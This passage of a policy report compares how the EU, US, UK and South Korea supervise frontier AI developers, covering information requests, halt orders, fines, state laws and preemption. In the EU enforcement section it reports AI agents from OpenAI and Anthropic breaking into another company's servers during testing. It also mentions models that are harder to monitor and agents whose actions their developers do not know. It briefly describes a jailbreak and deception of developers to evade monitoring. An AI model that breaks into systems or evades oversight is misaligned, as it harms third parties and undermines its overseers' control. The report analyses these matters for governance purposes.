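The applicant's complaint is also about sex discrimination, which Spain's equality body handles. Article 77 of the act lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the paperwork that the act makes companies keep. These bodies can't order a product off the market under the AI Act, but they can use the paperwork to enforce their own laws. An equality body could, for instance, find in the company's test records that the company knew before selling the tool that it ranked women lower.

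Before the Omnibus, fundamental rights authorities could use Article 77 to ask a company directly for its documentation. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which hands over what it has and obtains the rest from the company "without undue delay". If the documents don't settle whether the company broke the law, the fundamental rights authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

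A single channel spares companies from answering the same question several times, and the authority may already have the file. However, an equality body now depends on another agency's priorities, and the act sets no number of days for the reply. The European Parliament and Council softened the change by preserving any power these bodies have under other laws to question companies themselves, so its effect depends on how strong those laws are in each country.

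### The AI Office's powers over models

In the Paris version of the first section's example, the evaluator's employer left a dangerous test result out of a safety report about a general-purpose model. French authorities cannot punish the company for this under the *EU AI Act*, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on such models. They can only ask the Commission to act, and the Commission must entrust the enforcement work to the AI Office.

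All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

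The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation the act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance, including the missing test result. As Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, the Office must state in the request what it wants, why, and by when, and must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The evaluator can help most at this stage by telling the Office which test to ask about.

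If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or hire independent experts to do it. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts. The developer must give access to the model, and the Office can also ask for source code. The Office can therefore try to reproduce the evaluator's result rather than rely only on her word.

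Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That standard is easier to meet than the proof a US regulator might need for a halt order. A 10% chance of catastrophe would surely be a serious concern, so the argument would be over whether the evidence substantiates it. But the power is narrower than a full halt order. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but Article 93 doesn't mention stopping its training, or its use by the developer's own staff in California.

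Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion:

3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

That is about four times the usual maximum penalty that the FRONTIER Act would impose for a year-long violation. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million figure applies, which is 15% of its turnover. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must let the developer respond before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

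### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

Before July 2026, the AI Office had authority over an AI system (as opposed to a model) only if the system's provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus made this authority exclusive and extended it to systems whose model was developed by a sister company of the provider, and to AI that is part of the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU already regulates separately. It also made exceptions for areas that have their own supervisors.

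| Example | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | AI Office |
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that another company builds on a GPT model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| An employer that uses ChatGPT to rank applicants | National authority |
| An AI feature inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
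| A medical device that runs on its manufacturer's own general-purpose model | National authority for medical devices |
| A bank's credit-scoring system that runs on the bank's own model | National financial supervisor |

The case for centralising is that a handful of companies supply these products to the whole continent, and 27 national authorities could easily reach different views of the same chatbot. The drawback is that if a national authority suspects ChatGPT breaks the act, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will look into the matter.

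In return, the AI Office gained powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. National law may require them to get a judge's permission first. The judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the Office's case file or question whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For the developer with a turnover of €50 billion, that is about €6.8 million a day.

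These powers could also help regulators investigate models. Information from an inspection may be used for any purpose under the AI Act, so officials who visit a company about its chatbot could use what they find in a case about the model behind it. But they can enter only premises in the EU. Most frontier developers do their research in the United States, so inspectors are unlikely to find unpublished test results at, for example, a sales office in Dublin.

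### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be the better one, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. In one set of requests, the Office asked about the security of models, independent testing, and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

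Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but according to Mätzler these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be accurate. The older rules on models don't distinguish simple requests from other requests. Article 91 obliges the developer to supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if the developer doesn't. A developer would therefore take a considerable risk by ignoring one of these letters because of its title.

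A harder question is whether the act covers models that are still being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents. In October, the press reported that the AI Office was investigating the two companies, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that lawyers contested the act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes their argument that the act applies only to models on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

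The wording of the act gives the lawyers a decent case. It applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as placing a product on the market. The Commission can point to the act's preamble, which exempts models used purely for internal processes only if they don't affect people's rights. But courts can use a preamble only to interpret a law, not to add duties to it. OpenAI could also argue about timing, since the break-in happened some weeks before the Commission could impose fines. If the lawyers are right, the act has the same gap for internal models that Kwon and Casper found in American proposals, and only the EU's legislators can close it.

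According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been and which had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier requests. She also said the Commission could still open an investigation, which suggests that the October headlines were premature.

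Some campaigners want faster enforcement. Uuk reports that, in an open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already gives the AI Office much of the legal power it would need to do this, but the Office may not have the staff.

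The incidents are good evidence for the letter's point. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires, but ECO quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She did not attribute this only to secrecy. She said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case they can't report it.

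## Who can regulate AI companies in the United States?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. As of early December 2026, no federal statute gives any agency general power over frontier models, so federal officials must rely on laws passed for other purposes, such as consumer protection and export control. The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, mainly California and New York. Several bills in Congress would give a federal body such power, and some would override the state rules.

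### What federal agencies can compel

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. If the evaluator from the first section's example wrote to CAISI about the dangerous test result her employer left out of its safety report, CAISI could ask the company for the result, but the company could refuse.

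The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions to children. Section 5 of the same act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so the FTC could bring a case against an AI company that falsely told customers its model had passed every safety test.

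But the FTC can't normally fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It usually has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties only if the company breaks it. It also has to show that the practice misled or injured consumers, which is difficult if only the developer's own staff use the model. A developer also hasn't deceived anyone if it openly admits that its model is dangerous.

The Commerce Department has no general power over AI models either, but it runs the export control system, which it used in June 2026 to take two models off the market.

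### An export law used as a halt order

The Trump administration's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). It required the company to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all its customers, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

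Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the letter to Anthropic relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which covers emerging technologies. The order could apply to people inside the United States because, under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

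Lawyers disagree about whether this was legal, because someone who uses a chatbot receives its answers but not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog accepts that each answer is "released" to the user, but points out that the letter named the models, not particular answers. Commerce may have been targeting answers the models might give in future, but its own export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority is plausible but finds the facts unclear.

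Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. In the government's defence, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking tools, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a reasonable argument for a short suspension, but it would be more convincing if someone independent had then settled the dispute.

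The act makes that unlikely, because Congress exempted decisions under it from most of the ordinary rules on hearings and judicial review. A company is therefore largely limited to arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, would guarantee a hearing within weeks and then a court's review of the evidence. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said much the same.

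The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Before it ended, the government allowed some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. Mayer Brown adds that another developer, at the government's request, gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Commerce thus gained some control over releases without any new law. However, export law can keep foreigners from using a model but gives the government little power over one that Americans build and use entirely among themselves, however dangerous it is.

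### Executive orders, the Accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order can't give an agency power over companies that Congress hasn't given it. A new president can also revoke an order immediately. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used an old defence production law to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

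Trump signed his own AI order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order gave instructions to the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Commerce, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). The same article quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who complained that the action against Anthropic followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. One developer said publicly that month that it was still working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

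The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to set up four things:

- internal controls
- teams dedicated to oversight
- independent external auditors
- an independent committee to review what the auditors find

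These are sensible measures, and an auditor with good access might well find the evaluator's missing test result. But the Accord doesn't let any official punish a company that dismisses its auditor. If a company publicly promised audits and then secretly dropped them, the FTC might argue that it had deceived its customers, but the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to them. The FTC would have a weaker case against a company that dropped the audits openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the Accord but warned that one company breaking its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

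Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk. After Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that the industry should slow down, four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing them, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. A statute requiring the same restraint would largely remove this risk, because the companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with each other.

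Trump announced an "AI Force" on social media on 19 September and promised to appoint an AI czar. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, now calling it the Super Intelligence Force. Congress has passed no law giving the Force powers, so it can't fine a developer or order one to stop training a model, though it may influence how agencies use their powers. Trump pledged not to hinder the industry's growth when he introduced the Force, so he probably doesn't want it to act as a regulator.

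### The bills in Congress

The main proposals differ on which body should regulate frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give this role to the Department of Energy, which has long experience of testing nuclear weapons. The other proposals in the table rely on the Commerce Department. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating one of these but have published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it from Reuters' reporting.

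| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | A testing programme in the Energy Department | Commerce Department | A new office in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| **Main powers** | Demand code, data and model weights; fines of at least $1 million a day | Enforce a duty of care; perhaps demand proof of reasonable steps | Set minimum safety rules, license verifiers, seek fines | Register evaluators, receive incident reports |
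| **Halting a model** | No release unless the developer takes part in the programme | Government could block some unsafe models | Commerce Secretary's emergency order | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| **Court review** | Ordinary administrative law | Company could challenge the decision | After a department hearing | Before any halt |
| **State laws** | No clause overriding them | Would override state AI laws | July text bars new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Would override some laws on the same three subjects |

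None of these had become law by early December. Lau and colleagues report that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. One would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before its release. Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally requires every senator's consent, so a single objection can stop it. The failed attempts are therefore weak evidence of how many senators support the bills.

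#### The Senate talks

A duty of care would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but wouldn't list every step they must take. Its main advantage is that Congress needn't predict which safeguards will matter in three years. The disadvantage is that a company may not learn whether its precautions were adequate until a regulator or court judges them. Some cases would still be easy to judge. For example, a developer that found a dangerous ability in its model and left it out of the safety report would have trouble claiming it had taken reasonable care.

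The senators could not agree on who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any deal must make developers work with government experts to test their models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said it could not vote on a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress in January. On 4 December AP reported that Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

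#### The FRONTIER Act after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, has begun rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

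The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Her party will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so she would need at least four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, and she would need at least eleven Republican senators. Dropping Obernolte may produce a stronger bill, but it makes Republican votes harder to find.

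#### Anthropic's draft and its revisions

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The spokesperson said developers would also have to test those models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Anthropic argues that the country has no federal law on these risks and that the draft would supply one.

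The draft's coverage is also sensible, at least if it follows the framework Anthropic published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That would include a company that had spent billions but had no sales, which the FRONTIER Act's register would miss.

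The provisions on halting a model are much more restrictive. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce is the only federal body that could suspend a model, and it would have to ask a judge. After June, it is easy to see why Anthropic would want this. Baker Botts observes that no recent AI incident has come close to the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage. That doesn't show the threshold is too high, because it covers damage a model might do, and a halt is meant to prevent that damage.

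Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc reports that within days, Anthropic told lawmakers the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it.

On 30 November Amodei published an essay calling for considerably more regulation than the October draft. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, whereas the draft only required evaluators to register. Risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, and the government could block training or use if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Companies would remain liable for harm under existing law even if they followed the new rules. Amodei also proposed that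 developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help train the next one, to give researchers time to test the new model, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days. The gap is understandable, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would hold everyone back equally. Voluntary commitments tend to be modest for this reason.

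Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply to the CEO's essay: "Laws are better." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner would give NIST the leading role in testing models, while Representative Ted Lieu's kill switch bill relies on the Department of Homeland Security.

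Members of Congress also disagree over which of them should write the law. Some Democrats favour a special committee on AI, but several incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdictions.

### What the states already require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to match SB 53 more closely, which it did in 2026.

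| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Who brings penalty cases** | Attorney General | Attorney General |
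| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In California, one office collects reports and another goes to court. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal models. It must also let members of the public report incidents. Using existing offices costs little, but reports could easily end up with people who can't act on them. New York instead sends the reports to the regulator that supervises banks and insurers, where a new office will publish an annual report on AI safety.

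The evaluator's information would probably not count as an incident in California, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Harm from an actual catastrophe counts. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A test result that the company hid from the public fits none of these categories. A group of AI agents that broke into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone probably wouldn't either, unless they had also deceived their own developer in this way.

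She has a better case under another part of SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If the missing result concerned such a risk, the Attorney General could argue that omitting it made the report misleading. The company could defend itself by showing that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so her account of who decided to leave the result out would matter a great deal.

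A $1 million penalty would hardly affect a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, since it is only 0.002% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is about 1,500 times larger. Neither state law includes a halt order like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Both rely more on publicity and on the embarrassment a company would face if it were caught breaking its own safety framework.

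Illinois has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, and Utah came close to passing one. Utah's HB 286 used the 10^26 threshold and would have given developers 15 days to report incidents to the state's AI policy office. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill then died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, later defeated a sitting state senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

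States can also sue AI companies without a special AI law. Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues' September roundup. If the court agreed, Florida would in effect have obtained a halt order that no federal agency has the power to issue.

#### California's verifiers and auditors

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates one for registering AI auditors.

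A state that certifies an evaluator vouches for it to some extent, whereas a register mainly identifies the auditors to the state and potential customers. A certifying state can also refuse evaluators that lack the skill or independence to do the work. Bullock's warning that evaluators would compete to be lenient applies to any register that nobody polices. Certification can prevent such competition only if the state has staff who can recognise a poor evaluation.

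Suppose the evaluator's employer hires a certified outside organisation to check its safety report. The checker could notice a missing result by comparing the report with the company's records, but only if it can see all of them. If the company chooses which files to hand over, the checker might approve an incomplete report in good faith. The state's certification of the checker would then make that report look more reliable than it is.

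### One national rule or fifty?

Preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law, has been the most persistent dispute in American AI policy. The dispute is partly over who can preempt state law. Congress can do so by statute, but a president can't do so by executive order.

The technology industry first asked Congress to block state AI laws. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Companies must still obey a state law until the task force persuades a court that existing federal law or the Constitution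 forbids it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

#### The case for a single rule

Companies argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

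The cost argument is also much stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. A small company selling recruitment software in thirty states may face thirty sets of rules. The frontier laws affect only a few very large developers and use much the same definitions. A company that must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can send both reports within 72 hours.

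A better argument for federal rules is that only the federal government can do some of the work well. For example, testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, which state officials generally lack and national security agencies would be reluctant to share with fifty state offices. This argument supports creating a federal regulator, but Congress could do that without abolishing any state law.

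#### The case for state laws

The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. If Congress had passed the ten-year ban in 2025, SB 53 might never have taken effect, and Americans would now have neither state nor federal rules for frontier developers. States can also try different approaches and learn from each other. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that the spread of state laws has put pressure on Congress to act and made her more optimistic about a federal law.

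Opponents of preemption include Republicans. In a discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In June 2026, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a House draft. They warned that technology companies would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court. In September, a coalition including ARI (2026) urged Senate leaders to set binding federal standards and leave states free to go further.

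Supporters of state laws tend to overlook a weakness, which is that a few legislatures can end up setting policy for the whole country. A developer is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state. Voters in Ohio, for example, have no say in California's rules, though they can benefit from good ones and be harmed by badly designed ones.

#### A floor or a ceiling

Congress can override some state laws and leave others in force. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, it would void New York's deadline, but if it is a floor, it would leave that deadline in force and override only weaker state rules.

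The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to making federal rules the most that states can require of AI developers. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, although states could still pass rules to protect children. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, but she has not released the full text.

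Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In June it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Its October draft would have overridden some state laws. This was consistent with its June position only if the draft was rigorous enough to replace those laws. In a November essay, Amodei asked for federal minimum standards that states can exceed.

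A federal floor would protect most of what California and New York have done, but it would also lead to lawsuits over which laws count as stronger. A shorter deadline is clearly stricter than a longer one, but it is much less clear whether requiring a different kind of audit is more protective or merely different. SB 813 and AB 1405 raise a further problem because they regulate the people who check AI companies rather than the companies themselves. Even the July text, which restricts only duties that states place on developers, might leave both laws in place.

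## How do the UK, South Korea, Japan and China supervise AI?

Like the US federal government, the UK has no law on frontier models, and its regulators rely on statutes written for other purposes. South Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law, but only South Korea's includes fines. China has no general AI law, but it is the only one of the four that requires companies to pass a safety review before offering a chatbot to the public.

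### The UK: existing regulators and a voluntary institute

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none works only on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with AI that misuses personal data, and Ofcom with AI that produces illegal content online. In May 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the Minister for AI, described this policy to MPs as "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. The drawback is that regulators mostly get involved once a product is in use. Neither the ICO nor Ofcom can refuse a new AI product or require a company to get approval before releasing it.

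Within their own fields these regulators have considerable power. The ICO can demand information, ban a use of personal data, and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. When Meta launched an AI agent called Muse in the UK, the CMA got Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of an AI "nudify" site £50,000 for lacking proper age checks. Ofcom could have fined an ordinary pornography site for the same thing, since the British system typically applies general rules to AI.

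The evaluator in London would have trouble finding the right regulator. She could go to the ICO if the test result missing from her employer's safety report showed that the model leaks personal data. But if the result showed that the model can break into computer networks, her only option would be the AI Security Institute, which can request the result but cannot compel the company to provide it.

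#### The call for an AI bill

In January 2025 the government agreed that the most powerful AI systems needed their own legislation and said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to FIN's *Government responds on governance of AI* (2025). The government had done neither when the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The committee, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator.

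Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that companies would need the proposed regulator's approval before supplying or using systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The regulator could test systems, block their launch or order them off the market, and award remedies to individuals who could not afford to sue. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing. The committee also wants to go further than any binding law in the EU or the United States by banning the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that might escape human control.

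Existing regulators are less keen on creating a new one. They told the committee in February that the Equality Act largely covers discrimination by AI, that they lack resources, and that they would prefer a body to coordinate their work. The ICO said AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Their views are good evidence about discrimination and privacy, which they know well, though they also have an interest in keeping their responsibilities. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can plan cyberattacks, because such models fall outside those responsibilities.

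TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, accused the government of lacking urgency and warned against a wait-and-see approach. In its reply, which missed the two-month deadline, the government promised only to keep the current framework under review. It did not commit to an AI bill, a new regulator or a statutory basis for the institute. On the institute, this is a retreat from its January 2025 position. In a September letter to another committee, Narayan (2026) had said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", so it has not ruled out a bill.

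#### A second committee, and the Prime Minister

A committee of MPs reached a similar conclusion, though its report focuses more on the safety of frontier models than on human rights. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, make companies report incidents, or halt a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator that could pause risky training and suspend services.

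This regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Companies may be more open with the institute's testers if those testers can't punish them. But the regulator would depend on the institute's experts, and it could lose days in an emergency while they briefed it.

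The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Like the EU's AI Office, a British regulator could do little about research in California, but it would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his response, a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and an international agreement he hopes to reach while the UK leads the G20 in 2027. He wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, but for now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. However, the government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require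 essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials would then learn of an attack on a hospital, but perhaps not which AI model carried it out.

Some members of Parliament have proposed their own AI bills. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions the latest of several, an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. These private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support.

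### South Korea: a broad law with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the main supervisory role. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI and label its output. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and have people oversee it. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the ministry.

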